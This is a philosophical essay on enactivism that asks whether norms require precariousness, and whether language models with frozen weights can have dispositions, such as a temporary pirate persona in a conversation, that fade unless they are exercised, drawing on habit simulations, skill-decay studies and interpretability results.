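According to step 5 of the extended argument, a system has norms of its own only if it is precarious. The enactive case for this builds on Jonas's view that an organism, unlike a stone, has to keep itself going and can fail. A passage quoted in *Irruption Theory* connects this to the constant possibility of death and describes living as saying "yes to oneself". In *Life is precious because it is precarious*, Froese (2017) holds that an individual expresses a value inherent in its way of life when it actively adapts instead of passively disintegrating, and that this value is the ultimate source of more refined norms.

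Froese concedes that his answer won't satisfy anyone looking for a functionalist or logical solution, and he thinks there will be no such solution. This is candid, but a sceptic can accept every fact about how organisms resist disintegration and still ask why resisting it counts as *valuing* anything.

In *Living Systems*, Villalobos and Ward (2015) raise a version of this question. They find a tension between how enactivists describe organisms and what enactivists conclude from that description. Much of the description comes from Humberto Maturana, who developed the theory of autopoiesis with Varela. Maturana's theory avoids goals, choices and values altogether. Yet Maturana and the enactivists agree that an animal's movements affect what it senses and what it senses affects its movements, in a loop with no beginning or end.

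Villalobos and Ward argue that if sensing and acting form a loop that passes through the environment, then the environment is just another link in it. Nothing about the loop makes the rest of the animal's activity point towards that link in particular. We see the animal as directed towards its surroundings because we are in those surroundings ourselves. Enactivists therefore can't derive a direction from the loop's circularity.

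An enactivist might say that the direction comes from the organism's make-up, which ties a bacterium to sugar and not to other substances. But a flame depends on oxygen and is unaffected by argon, and Villalobos and Ward see no reason to say that oxygen appears valuable to the flame. Similarly, the fabric of a chair responds to the sitter's weight but not to his hair colour. They argue that if neither circularity nor this selectiveness produces values on its own, enactivists need to explain why the combination should.

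Villalobos and Ward deliberately leave adaptivity out of their discussion, and the best reply is to bring it back in. Di Paolo adds precariousness and adaptivity to self-production, and each addresses a different part of the objection. Precariousness shows that the links in the loop are not all alike, whatever the observer's position, because when a bacterium is broken up, its internal processes run down while the water and sugar remain. Adaptivity gives a system's activity a direction, because an adaptive system responds differently depending on whether it is moving towards its limits or away from them.

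I̶n this reply, precariousness and adaptivity have distinct jobs, which goes some way towards the explanation that Villalobos and Ward asked for.

It also explains why a flame isn't a counterexample, since a flame is precarious but not adaptive. But it doesn't show that moving away from the limit is *good* for the bacterium, rather than just something the bacterium tends to do.

Some enactivists would appeal to experience to supply the missing step. Bogotá (2024), in *Life, sense-making, and subjectivity*, holds that the enactive conception of life and mind requires phenomenology, the study of experience from the first-person point of view. Villalobos and Ward leave room for this defence by allowing that enactivists might justify their attitude to living things on other grounds. But people know only their own lives from the inside, so extending the conclusion to bacteria, or denying it to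 machines, depends on how similar they are to us.

Villalobos and Ward's objection doesn't refute step 5, because they deny that certain features of organisms are *sufficient* for norms, whereas step 5 claims that precariousness is *necessary*. If a flame is precarious but has no norms, step 5 can still be true, just as fire needs fuel even though a pile of wood can sit unlit.

Functionalists challenge step 5. They hold that what matters about a mind is how its states work together, whatever it is made of. A functionalist can say that a system has norms if it detects and corrects its errors in the right way, whether or not it risks falling apart. A person whose body could never be damaged or die could still get a date wrong, lose at chess or break a promise, and it's hard to believe that these would stop being failures because she was immortal.

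An enactivist can reply that her habits might still be precarious. She would lose her skill at the cello if she stopped playing, so she would still have something to maintain. The functionalist would then have to imagine that her habits were permanent too. In that case an enactivist might say that she had reached indifferent permanence, and that any remaining standards belonged to the people around her. I don't think we can settle so strange a case by intuition, but if she got a date wrong, it would still seem to be her mistake.

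Functionalists can also argue from the glider. Di Paolo claims that precariousness is at odds with functionalism because it refers to the impermanence of a system's material, which no description of the system's functions could capture. Yet Beer and colleagues calculated the glider's dependencies and its limit exactly, and a glider behaves the same on any computer or on squared paper. So at least its systemic and processual fragility can be described without mentioning any particular material. Di Paolo could answer that the glider's grid never decays, while real organisms have no guarantee that their material will last, but this answer relies on thermodynamic fragility.

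Enactivists therefore have to decide whether norms require only processual fragility or thermodynamic fragility as well. If processual fragility is enough, a program could in principle have it, and frozen weights are important evidence that today's networks don't. If norms also require thermodynamic fragility, no program has norms just by being a program, even if its weights change constantly. An enactivist who takes that view could argue for step 6 without mentioning frozen weights, but would still have to consider the machines that run the programs.

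## Habits that depend on being exercised

Enactivists base the link between precariousness and exercise largely on habits. Egbert and Barandiaran took their definition of a habit from Barandiaran's 2008 doctoral thesis, *Mental Life*, which calls it "a self-sustaining pattern of sensorimotor coordination". In such a pattern, the behaviour and the mechanisms behind it stabilise each other.

A Londoner who looks right before stepping off the kerb has a habit in this sense. Connections in her brain make her turn her head, and each turn strengthens them slightly. London traffic also sustains the habit, because the cars nearest her come from the right. If she moves to Paris, where they come from the left, she will have to stop looking right first, and the definition implies that the connections behind the old habit will then weaken.

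"Habit" also has a less demanding sense, which a neural network easily satisfies. *A genealogical map of the concept of habit* (Barandiaran and Di Paolo, 2014) traces two traditions of thought about habits. In the associationist tradition, which runs from Locke and Hume to the behaviourists, a habit is a link between two elements that grows stronger when one repeatedly follows the other. Training gives a language model many habits of this sort, including the link between "Elephants don't play" and "chess". But such a link could last for ever once formed, so an associationist habit need not be precarious. Barandiaran's definition belongs to the organicist tradition, which goes back to Aristotle and treats a habit as partly produced by its own performance.

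### A robot whose habits can fade

Egbert and Barandiaran built a simulation to show how a habit could keep itself going. Their robot runs on what they call an iterant deformable sensorimotor medium, rather than a neural network. The medium is a growing collection of records of what the robot has done. Each record, or node, stores the robot's sensorimotor state (its sensor and motor readings) at one moment, how that state was changing, and a weight that starts at zero.

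When the robot returns to a similar state, the nodes near that state affect its motors in two ways. They push the motors to change as they did before, and they pull the robot towards the states the nodes recorded. Heavier nodes have more influence. The robot therefore tends to repeat what it did in similar circumstances. The program adds new nodes only where the existing ones are sparse or have faded.

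A node's weight, w, changes according to the equation

dw/dt = −1 + 10d

where d measures how close the robot's present state is to the one the node recorded:

d = 2 / (1 + exp(1000D²))

Here D is the distance between the two states, with every sensor and motor reading scaled from 0 to 1. d is 1 when the states are identical and falls quickly towards 0 as they move apart.

The −1 is a constant decay that affects every node. The other term is reinforcement, which a node receives only when the robot's state is close to the one the node recorded. While the robot is exactly at that recorded state, the node gains a net 9 units of weight per unit of time. The two terms cancel at a distance of about 0.054, and beyond that the node loses weight. A node's weight would hold steady if the robot spent a tenth of its time exactly at the node's state and the rest elsewhere.

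A separate formula converts a node's weight into its influence, which starts at 1 and can rise to at most 2. If the robot never comes back, the node's influence falls to about 0.15 after 1,000 units of time and about 0.013 after 2,000.

In the simplest experiment with a lamp, the robot moved along a line and had one motor and one light sensor. For the first 20 time units, a training program drove the motor, rocking the robot back and forth on one side of the lamp. The medium then took control, and the robot kept rocking at about the same speed and distance. When Egbert and Barandiaran moved it back to its starting place, it soon resumed the same movement.

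They then gave a robot two wheels and two directional light sensors and put it in a square arena with a lamp in the middle. Training lasted 100 units of time. One version of the robot learned to drive towards the lamp, another to weave from side to side as it approached, and a third to avoid the lamp. Every 50 units, they moved the robot to a random position. The robots kept to their trained behaviour, including the weaving, for longer than the original nodes could have stayed effective without reinforcement. Approaching the lamp took the robot back through states near the nodes that had made it approach. Those nodes regained weight, making the robot more likely to approach again.

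Training wasn't essential. In another experiment the medium started with 5,000 nodes scattered by random walks, and the robot still settled into repeated movements, such as circling the lamp in a square with rounded corners. Some of these patterns ended themselves. One robot turned in tight loops that took it slightly closer to the lamp each time, until it reached a region where other nodes took over.

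Ramírez-Vizcaya and Froese describe a later model in which the robot also sensed a simulated blood-sugar level. In several trials, only habits that kept the level within healthy limits lasted, because a pattern can recur only if the conditions for it recur. Habits in these models therefore need exercise to last, but exercise alone is not enough.

Egbert and Barandiaran conclude that a habit disappears when something prevents the robot from performing it. They infer this from how the medium works, since none of their experiments blocks an established habit. Their equations suggest that decay alone need not end a habit. The motors follow a weighted average of the nearby nodes, so if all the nodes behind a habit have faded to the same degree and nothing stronger is near, their shares of the average are unchanged and they will steer the robot much as before. The habit is lost when newer or more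 recently visited nodes outweigh them. Exercise therefore preserves a habit both by making up for decay and by keeping the habit's nodes stronger than others nearby.

The paper also contains a close parallel to a deployed network. Egbert and Barandiaran trained a version of the medium with two motors and no sensors to move the motor settings in a circle. They then plotted what would happen if the medium were "frozen", with no changes in weight and no new nodes. The frozen medium still drew the motor settings back to the trained circle from a random starting point. Over a short period, an observer who saw only the behaviour might not be able to tell the frozen medium from the normal one, but in the frozen medium circling does nothing to preserve the tendency to circle.

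Egbert and Barandiaran warn against identifying a habit with its nodes, because the habit also includes the repeated performance that maintains them. If they are right, a file of weights could be at most one part of a habit. They also point out that their model has no thermodynamics. Its habits don't physically wear out, but they still have the processual fragility that premise 1 needs.

### An illustration with numbers

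The effect of a break in exercise is easier to see in a simpler model. The numbers here are invented for illustration and describe no real habit. Let s be the strength of a habit, from 0 to 1, and suppose that each day it changes by

−0.1s + 0.5s²(1 − s)

The first term is decay, which removes a tenth of the habit's strength each day. The second term, reinforcement from exercise, contains s² because a stronger habit is exercised more often, and 1 − s because there is less left to gain as the habit nears full strength.

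The two terms balance when s(1 − s) = 0.2, which gives s ≈ 0.28 and s ≈ 0.72. A habit that starts above 0.28 settles at 0.72. One that starts below 0.28 dies out even if the person is free to perform it, because the person performs it too rarely to offset the decay.

Suppose a habit's strength has settled at 0.72 and an injury then stops all exercise. Only decay acts, so the strength falls by a tenth each day until the person recovers.

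| Days without exercise | Strength when exercise resumes | What happens next |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.724 | The habit stays as it is |
| 5 | 0.427 | It recovers |
| 9 | 0.280 | It recovers, but takes about two months to reach 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.252 | It goes on shrinking and is lost |

A habit can thus depend on exercise without needing it every day. This one survives nine days off but not ten.

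A frozen disposition neither decays nor gets reinforced, so its strength, s, never changes and there is no threshold. A frozen disposition with a strength of 0.1 would stay at 0.1, whereas the habit would die out from that strength.

### Skills that last for years

Decay is an assumption written into the equations of both models. The models show that a disposition could depend on being exercised, but whether human habits do is an empirical question. Someone who can still ride a bicycle after ten years without practice seems to be evidence that some do not.

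Psychologists have studied the loss of unused skills for more than a century. Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998), in *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*, pooled 189 results from 53 articles. They subtracted the average score straight after training from the average score after a break, then divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores vary. A result of −1 means the average fell by one standard deviation. Their breakdown by length of break covers 178 of the results.

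| Time without practice | Number of results | Average change, in standard deviations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Less than 1 day | 3 | +0.02 |
| 1 to 7 days | 89 | −1.01 |
| 8 to 14 days | 13 | −1.52 |
| 15 to 28 days | 19 | −0.93 |
| 29 to 90 days | 33 | −0.65 |
| 91 to 180 days | 7 | −1.39 |
| 181 to 365 days | 11 | −1.03 |
| More than 365 days | 3 | −1.27 |

These are large losses. If scores follow a bell curve, a change of −1.27 takes the average person down to about the tenth percentile of the scores before the break. (The article's abstract gives a slightly larger loss, −1.4, for breaks of more than a year.)

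The losses do not grow steadily, however. People who had gone one to three months without practice had apparently lost less than people who had gone a week. Each row combines different studies of different tasks, so the table doesn't show the forgetting curve of any one skill. Half the results come from the first week, and only three come from breaks of more than a year, which matter most for the cyclist.

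The average change also differed by type of task, at −0.75 for physical tasks and −1.15 for cognitive ones. Arthur and colleagues found more decay in continuous tasks, such as tracking a moving target, than in tasks with a fixed sequence of steps, such as a pilot's checks before take-off. They had expected the opposite, and suspected that the result arose because so many of the continuous tasks in their sample were cognitive. A later meta-analysis, *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, found more decay in tasks with a fixed sequence. Cycling is both physical and continuous, so one would expect the skill to last.

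Cyclists also tend to keep practising long after they have learned to ride. Earlier reviews treated this "overlearning" as the best protection against decay. Arthur and colleagues found only a weak effect, but just 30 of their results included any information about it.

A much larger review, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), covers 1,344 results from 457 reports on skills that involve movement. Unlike the earlier reviews, it treats time without practice as continuous, which makes it possible to estimate a rate of decay. On average, people lost half of their training gains in accuracy after about 6.5 months without practice, and half of their gains in speed after about 13 months.

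Some skills last much longer than these averages imply. In *Microsurgical skill decay in novices one year after training*, beginners retested after a year had kept about 76 per cent of their improvement in speed and 68 per cent of their reduction in errors, although the second estimate is very uncertain. In *A Delayed Advantage*, older adults learned to tap a sequence of keys. Seven months after training, those who had practised in the evening took 1.63 seconds per sequence, up from 1.25, but their accuracy had not fallen (it went from 94 to 96 per cent), so one part of a skill can evidently fade while another lasts.

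The simplest enactive reply is that a habit that decays slowly still decays. If the habit in the illustration above lost a thousandth of its strength each day instead of a tenth, it would settle close to full strength, and it could go without exercise for about seventeen years before exercise could no longer restore it. Someone who tested it after two or three years would find it weaker but easy to restore.

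This reply works only if there is some decay. These studies establish that trained skills typically fade without practice, at rates that vary a great deal, but they don't settle whether cycling does. None of them gives a rate of loss over decades.

Enactivists can add that an unused skill usually gets some support from other activities. The lapsed cyclist still walks, runs and catches her balance, and premise 1 already allows the exercise of some dispositions to sustain another. Her skill is also not passively stored, because her brain cells keep replacing the molecules they are made of. But her body does this whether or not she exercises any skill, so it is better evidence that she is precarious than that her skill is.

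Being able to do something is also different from being in the habit of doing it. Segundo-Ortin quotes Di Paolo and colleagues' remark that a habit "calls" for its exercise. Someone who cycled to work for years and then took the train for ten may still ride well, but she no longer reaches for her helmet in the morning because she has lost the habit of cycling. The skill studies measure ability, so the survival of a skill doesn't show that the corresponding habit has survived.

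Even so, an example from the enactivists' own work suggests that some habits survive long breaks. James and Loaiza (2020), in *Coenhabiting Interpersonal Inter-Identities in Recurrent Social Interaction*, describe old friends who fall back into an accent and gestures that neither has used since they last met. They do this without trying, so the inclination has lasted as well as the ability. James and Loaiza argue that relationships don't simply go dormant between meetings, because people think about each other, imagine future meetings and look after shared homes. This is more convincing for a marriage than for an accent that neither friend has thought about in ten years. To explain the accent, enactivists would have to argue that the habit is decaying, but slowly.

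### Organisms that stop

Dormant organisms pose a harder problem because their self-maintenance seems to stop altogether. In 2023 Anastasia Shatilovich and colleagues described a new species of nematode, a tiny roundworm, from individuals that had revived after about 46,000 years in the Siberian permafrost. The worms had been in cryptobiosis, a state in which an animal's metabolism is too low to detect. Once thawed, they reproduced in the laboratory. The age comes from radiocarbon dating of plant material found with the worms, so it depends on the worms being as old as the plants.

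Other animals survive shorter periods of cryptobiosis, so the philosophical problem does not depend on the exact figure. A frozen worm does nothing to maintain itself. The cold preserves it, much as a disk preserves a file, and once thawed it can crawl and feed as before. If precariousness required uninterrupted self-maintenance, the worm would not be precarious while frozen, even though enactivists developed the idea to describe organisms.

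Di Paolo's definition gives this result because in the permafrost there is almost no process to run down. A worm ground to a paste would keep about as well at that temperature as a whole one, although the paste could not be revived. In water at room temperature, the chemistry of the paste would soon fail, while the intact worm would keep going.

The enactive reply is that a revived worm must maintain itself again. As soon as it thaws, its tissues start to break down and its metabolism has to repair them, and it will die if it doesn't find food. Decay and upkeep stopped together, and they resume together. When an operator loads a model with frozen weights, neither begins. The comparison between a frozen worm and a stored file therefore leaves out what happens when each becomes active. (Pausing a model in the middle of a conversation is a different case, because it interrupts the running process.)

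The reply raises a problem for enactivists who follow Jonas, because these worms apparently persisted for thousands of years in a state much like the "indifferent permanence" that Di Paolo contrasts with life. Enactivists can answer that a frozen worm is not alive but can live again, or that it is alive and a living thing need not be precarious at every moment. Either answer is compatible with premise 1 if the premise applies to periods of activity.

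### A better first premise

The cyclist and the worm both show that the original wording, on which a disposition's persistence depends on its own exercise, is too simple. A better version would be:

1. A disposition is precarious only if, while the system that has it is active, continued exercise is needed to keep the disposition from eventually fading. The exercise may be of that disposition or of others in the same network.

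The word "eventually", which Ramírez-Vizcaya and Froese already use in their account of precariousness, allows for skills that fade over years. The restriction to active periods allows for dormancy, and the last sentence covers the cyclist who has kept her balance by walking.

To be precarious in this sense, a habit must fade without exercise and last with it. A tattoo fades over decades, but it isn't precarious because nothing its owner does with it restores the ink.

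The word "eventually" also makes the premise harder to test, since a defender can always ask for a longer wait. Anyone who claims a particular skill is precarious therefore needs evidence that it fades, such as a measured rate of loss. If a skill lasted a lifetime without any related exercise, it would not be precarious, even though the person who had it would be. Enactivists can accept that result, because they don't need every human ability to be precarious.

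A network with frozen weights is still not precarious under the new wording. Its dispositions do not fade while it runs, so they do not need to be exercised to persist.

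## The stored file and the running process

According to premise 2 of the frozen-weights argument, a deployed network's parameter file fixes its dispositions. But "the network" can mean the file on a disk, the mathematical function that the file defines, or the process that runs in a data centre while a chatbot answers a question. Some critics argue that certain dispositions belong to the running process, which is much less durable than the file.

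### File, function and episode

A parameter file is a physical record. Together with a program that carries out the network's operations, it defines a function from texts to probabilities for the next token. A running episode, by contrast, happens at a particular time and ends when the program discards the context and the key-value cache.

The function can't be precarious, but only because it is an abstract object, like the function that doubles a number, which always turns 3 into 6. When a developer changes the weights, the new weights define a different function and the old one stays the same. So if dispositions belonged to the function, even a network that constantly learned and forgot would have no precarious dispositions. A cellist wouldn't have any either, since someone could in principle write down the function that describes how she would respond to every situation on a given day,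 and that function would never change. Precariousness therefore only makes sense for something that can lose its dispositions.

A model's stored file and a single conversation with it can both lose tendencies. Suppose a user called Ana asks a chatbot to talk like a pirate. For the rest of the conversation, it tends to call her Ana and to say "arr". Meanwhile, the same model, with the same weights, is answering thousands of other people, and it has no tendency to call them Ana.

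A defender of premise 2 can reply that the file had already fixed how the model would respond to such a request. The file does fix that conditional tendency, but once Ana has made the request, the episode also has a tendency that isn't conditional on it. Similarly, any wood will burn if it is dry, but a particular log is ready to catch fire only while it is dry, and a night of rain removes that readiness without changing the wood's chemistry. A disposition is *local* if an episode has it only because of what is in the episode's context. The file alone doesn't fix local dispositions, because they also depend on the context, which the file doesn't fix.

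### Chalmers's candidates

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers considers several things that a chatbot user might be talking to. His candidates help show what a local disposition could belong to, though he isn't asking about precariousness. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) sets out the candidates and his reasons for choosing among them.

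Chalmers's first candidate is the model, the function that the architecture and weights define. He rejects it because it is abstract and doesn't change during a conversation, and because it behaves so differently in different contexts that no single description of its character fits. He also considers the hardware instance, a particular machine running the model. But a service may process one message in New York and the next in Texas, and each machine may handle many conversations at once.

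A virtual instance is the model as it runs on one conversation, regardless of which machines run it. This fits better, but some products switch models partway through a conversation, for instance by sending a hard question to a slower "reasoning" model. Chalmers therefore prefers what he calls a thread, a series of instances in which each is the successor of the one before. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025) quotes his definition of a successor as an instance that receives another instance's conversational history as its context.

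Ana's pirate could be a virtual instance or a thread. Either would give the critics something that has local dispositions and lasts longer than a single calculation, but that wouldn't make it precarious. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* reports Chalmers's comparison with a shopping cart on a website, which is real and persists even though its data may sit on several machines. The comparison is a good reply to the idea that an interlocutor needs its own computer, but it doesn't show precariousness, because a book stays in the cart even when the customer stops shopping.

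Jonathan Birch, another philosopher, doubts that there is a lasting interlocutor. He argues that each step in a conversation is a separate processing event, and he compares a chatbot's user to a patient who sees a different doctor at every appointment. Each new doctor has the notes but is still a different doctor. If he is right, the critics have no continuing process to appeal to, because only a transcript carries over from one message to the next.

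Beckmann and Butlin reply that much more than the transcript carries over from one token to the next. They calculate that in Llama 3 70B, a model far smaller than today's largest, the prediction made at the 101st token draws on 64,000 links to earlier positions (8 attention calculations in each of 80 layers, for each of the 100 earlier tokens). Each link carries 128 numbers. Some of what the links carry resembles an intention. In one experiment, researchers asked Anthropic's model Claude to write a line rhyming with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". An internal representation of "rabbit" was active at the line break, before Claude had written any of the new line, and it steered the line towards that ending.

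This plan is a state of the episode and is not written in the transcript. Beckmann and Butlin imagine replacing the model just after the words "His hunger". The new model can't use the old cache, so it must process the text again with its own weights, and it may settle on a different ending. If the service instead moves the conversation to another server running the same model, that server usually rebuilds the cache from the text, which restores the plan apart from tiny numerical differences.

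Barandiaran and Almendros describe the bare language model as purely reactive, and they are right that nothing inside it has to survive between messages. In that sense, the model is stateless. But the text of Ana's conversation is saved in its own file, which can sit on a disk overnight just as the parameter file does.

*On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* goes further and concludes that if threads exist, they exist only at the level of single tokens. Some models use different subsets of their weights for different tokens, and the essay predicts, without having tried it, that two different models taking turns token by token would still produce a coherent answer. This is plausible for the answer's topic and style, which any good model can pick up from the text. It is less plausible for the rabbit, since Beckmann and Butlin's example shows how a change of model could disrupt a plan.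 In either case, the critics still have to show that an episode's activity sustains its local dispositions.

### Context as a temporary change of weights

*Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) shows mathematically that giving a network some context has exactly the same effect on its output as removing the context and changing certain weights instead. This makes it hard to argue, in defence of premise 2, that local dispositions are not really dispositions of the network because they are not in its weights.

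The result concerns a single block of the network, in which attention produces a list of numbers and the next layer multiplies that list by a table of weights, W. Let a be the list that attention produces without the context, and a′ the list it produces with the context. Dherin and colleagues prove that the smallest change to W that makes up for removing the context is

ΔW = W(a′ − a)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

where aᵀ is the list a written as a row and ‖a‖² is its squared length. Multiplying a column by a row in this way always gives a table whose rows are all multiples of one row. Mathematicians say that such a table has rank one, the lowest rank that any change can have. (*A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extends the analysis, and the change to the weights still has rank one.)

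For example, let W be the table with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), which leaves any list of two numbers unchanged. Suppose attention produces (1, 0) without the context and (1, 1) with it.

- With the context, the layer multiplies (1, 1) by W and gets (1, 1).
- The difference that the context makes, a′ − a, is (0, 1). The formula turns this into the change [[0, 0], [1, 0]].
- Adding the change to W gives [[1, 0], [1, 1]]. Without the context, the layer multiplies (1, 0) by this new table and again gets (1, 1).

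Someone who saw only the output could not tell whether the network had the context or the altered weights. The stored W remains [[1, 0], [0, 1]] throughout. Dherin and colleagues call the change implicit because the hardware never performs the calculation with the altered weights.

They also checked the result in a ten-layer network that they had trained on simple prediction problems. The outputs with the context matched those with the altered weights to about one part in a million. They then compared the implicit weight changes with those that ordinary training would make on the same examples. The two sets of changes reduced the network's errors in similar ways and pointed in similar directions.

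The formula doesn't show that the network has learned anything, because it holds for any weights, including the random ones a network has before training. The change also depends on which token the network is processing. Suppose that for another token attention produces (0, 1) without the context and (1, 1) with it. The required change is then [[0, 1], [0, 0]]. The earlier change wouldn't work here, because the altered table leaves (0, 1) as it is instead of turning it into (1, 1). So a context corresponds to a different weight change for each token, rather than to a single new set of weights.

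Dherin and colleagues did find that one fixed change could approximate a context's effect. Using a one-layer network, they calculated the change from up to 100 sample tokens and tested it on 100 others. The approximation improved with more samples. An operator who could do this for a full-sized model might store Ana's pirate as a small addition to the parameter file.

That possibility helps the critics. If a tendency to talk like a pirate would count as a disposition when stored in the weights, it should also count when a context produces the same behaviour. Premise 3 is unaffected, because the file stays the same. But premise 2 is false if it means that the file fixes all of a deployed network's dispositions.

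### Models that react to their own output

Local dispositions could come entirely from the user, as Ana's pirate does at first, but the critics' case is stronger if the model's own output helps produce them. In autoregression, a model's output returns to it as input. Barandiaran and Almendros call this a kind of "externalized" feedback and regard it as essential to how these models function. They also concede that it lets a model reshape the landscape it rolls through.

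How much they concede depends on what "the landscape" means. If it means the whole function, including its responses to every possible text, then no output ever alters it, and each new token only moves the model to a different place on it. This reading favors the defenders of premise 2. If it means the set of probabilities at a given moment, each token does change it, which favors the critics, but both readings describe the same calculation.

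In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) looked for evidence that a model treats its own text differently from other text. By "enaction" they mean that a model acts as a character instead of predicting one from the outside, which is not Varela's sense. They measured the entropy of the model's predictions, which is how spread out the probabilities are. Entropy is 0 when the model is certain of the next token, and about 0.69 when only two tokens are possible and they are equally likely.

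Across several families of models, entropy was three to four times lower when a model continued its own text. For one 70-billion-parameter version of Llama, median entropy was 0.02 on its own turns in a conversation and 1.74 on ordinary web pages. An entropy of 1.74 corresponds to a choice among nearly six equally likely tokens.

Asvin G. and Lindsey also gave each of five chat models all five models' answers to the same 20 questions, because chat replies may be more predictable than web pages. Every model had lower entropy on its own answers than on the other models' answers. The difference was almost absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and reached between 0.1 and 0.4 at about 70 billion. It was also absent in a model trained only to predict text, and appeared after the model was further trained to respond as an assistant.

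Surprise seems to be part of the explanation. Models carry an internal representation of how unlikely the latest token was, given their previous prediction. When the researchers shifted this representation towards lower surprise, entropy fell, and shifting it the other way raised entropy. This could create a loop, in which predictable output makes the next prediction more confident, and a more confident prediction leads to more predictable output. In a separate test, they set a model to favour its most likely tokens, and its entropy fell as the text went on.

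Further training produced the effect, so the file still fixes how a model reacts to its own text, but not which loop a given episode will enter. Some evidence also suggests that a commitment can persist within an episode without being renewed. Given an open request such as "Think of a food", the chat model usually settled on a topic before producing its first word. Asvin G. and Lindsey asked it to answer and then say whether someone else had written the start of its answer. After the answer was complete, they replaced the cached data for the user's question with data from a question about a specific food, such as haggis. In all eight subject areas they tried, this could make the model wrongly say that someone else had started its answer, though the timing that worked varied.

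So the original data must still have been available at the end, and the model used them when needed. These experiments used simple questions and models well behind the current best, and the researchers don't claim to know the full mechanism. But the results fit what we would expect from a model that has access to its whole context, where old tokens stay in place whether or not anything refers to them.

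### A pattern that must keep going

In such a model, Ana's request to talk like a pirate also remains in the context, so it would still be available after the chatbot had spent an hour on plain recipes. The request might have less effect as more text is added, but the design doesn't require it to fade. The critics' argument is strongest for models that lose information unless they repeat it.

One way to build such a model is to give it a sliding context window, so that the program passes on only the most recent tokens, say the last 1,000. Ana's request therefore drops out after 1,000 more tokens. If the chatbot has been saying "arr" throughout, its recent replies may be enough to keep it talking like a pirate, and those replies will support later ones in turn. If it produces 1,000 tokens of plain computer code instead, the window no longer contains any pirate talk, although the weights are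 the same in both cases.

A recurrent network can lose information more gradually. It combines tokens in a running summary of fixed size instead of keeping each one, and some designs multiply the old summary by a number slightly below 1 at each step. Dherin and colleagues' result also applies to recurrent networks, so as the trace of Ana's request fades, the equivalent weight change fades too. In these terms, the network has a temporary adjustment that will disappear unless its own behaviour keeps renewing it.

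A simple model shows how such a pattern could depend on exercise. As with the habit that faded during an injury, the numbers are invented. Let s, from 0 to 1, be the strength of pirate talk in the summary, and let q be the chance that the next token adds to it. At each token, s changes to

0.99s + 0.01q

and, when the chatbot is free to talk as it likes, q = s² / (s² + (1 − s)²). A strong pattern is therefore likely to be repeated, and a weak one is not. On average, a pattern above 0.5 grows until it reaches full strength, and one below 0.5 dies out. When a user pastes in a document, q is 0 and the pattern loses one per cent of its strength with every token. Starting from full strength, it can survive 68 tokens of this, but not 69.

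This meets the revised first premise, because while the system is active, the disposition lasts if exercised and fades otherwise. A real model might not behave this way, and existing experiments don't settle the matter. Asvin G. and Lindsey asked five models to talk like pirates, and each still had its lowest entropy on its own pirate text, but the instruction was present throughout. Testing the critics' case would require removing the instruction and measuring how long the model kept talking like a pirate.

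Users also help sustain or end such patterns. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* notes that a user can tell a chatbot to act as a computer program and output only code. But a cellist also depends on a cello and somewhere to play it, and this kind of dependence does not by itself rule out precariousness, because Di Paolo's definition allows for help from the surroundings.

An enactivist might object that pirate talk doesn't sustain the weights that make it possible. Di Paolo made a similar point about Bittorio, whose patterns don't sustain the rules that generate them. But excluding the pirate for this reason would also exclude the robot whose habits fade. Driving towards the lamp restored the weights of the robot's nodes, but not the equation by which those weights rose and fell. In the chatbot, the context or summary corresponds to the nodes, and the frozen parameters correspond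 to the equation. Anyone who accepts the robot's habits as self-sustaining patterns should therefore accept a pirate of this kind as one too.

### Tokens and clock time

Defenders of the frozen-weights argument can answer that the pattern doesn't fade over time. It weakens only when the model processes a token. If Ana goes to bed mid-conversation, the operator can save the context and the cache, or just the text, and nothing will have changed when she returns. The table uses the same invented numbers to compare pauses with interruptions that the model has to process.

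| What happens | Tokens processed | Strength afterwards | Does the pattern recover? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana pauses for a second | 0 | 1 | It has lost nothing |
| Ana pauses for a year | 0 | 1 | It has lost nothing |
| She pastes in a short paragraph | 50 | 0.61 | Yes |
| She pastes in a page | 200 | 0.13 | No |

The model could read a page in less than a second. A pattern that survives a year of neglect and then disappears in a moment doesn't seem much like a cellist's skill. Her skill fades on holiday unless she plays, because she can't pause her nerve cells while she is away.

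The revised first premise already allows for this contrast, because it applies only while the system is active. A paused episode is as inactive as the worm in the permafrost, and its fading resumes when the episode does. The worm is therefore a better comparison for an episode than for a parameter file.

The robot's habits don't fade in clock time either. The equation for its nodes uses the simulation's own units of time, so if Egbert and Barandiaran had paused the program for a week, every node would have kept its weight. Defenders who insist on clock time would have to say that the robot's habits aren't precarious either. They could accept that, but they would then be relying on thermodynamic fragility, whereas premise 1 is about processual fragility.

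Defenders of the frozen-weights argument have a better answer in ordinary cases, where the conversation is saved. When a model can see the whole conversation, the text preserves its local dispositions much as the parameter file preserves its other dispositions. Ana's name stays in the record even if the chatbot never uses it. Unlike the parameter file, the text grows as the model runs, but adding new text does not maintain what is already there. The frozen-weights argument therefore extends to most local dispositions if the saved conversation is counted along with the weights.

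The frozen-weights argument doesn't extend to a pattern that the model has to keep regenerating. A log might contain Ana's original request long after it had left the sliding window, but the log wouldn't affect the model unless someone put the request back. If someone did, the pirate persona would return, as a cellist might recover her skill through lessons. Saved copies can therefore undo the loss, which raises the separate question of whether such a loss is ever final. But the pattern would still have needed continued use to keep from fading.

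Premise 2 should therefore be narrower:

2. A deployed network's parameter file fixes the dispositions that the network brings to every running episode.

With this change, the argument still shows that the tendency to say "chess" after "Elephants don't play" is not precarious, but it no longer shows that every disposition of a running model is secure. Models with frozen weights can have windows and fading summaries, and a long conversation with GPT-3 could continue only if the program dropped or condensed the oldest text.

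The exception matters more for the further argument about norms, which works only if nothing else belonging to the network is precarious. A defender of step 6 can no longer infer that from frozen weights alone. Being precarious doesn't give the pirate norms of its own, since a candle flame is also precarious and has none. To be adaptive in Di Paolo's sense, the model would also have to respond to signs that the pattern was fading by acting to preserve it, for instance by talking more like a pirate after a long stretch of code.

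## Dependence on running hardware

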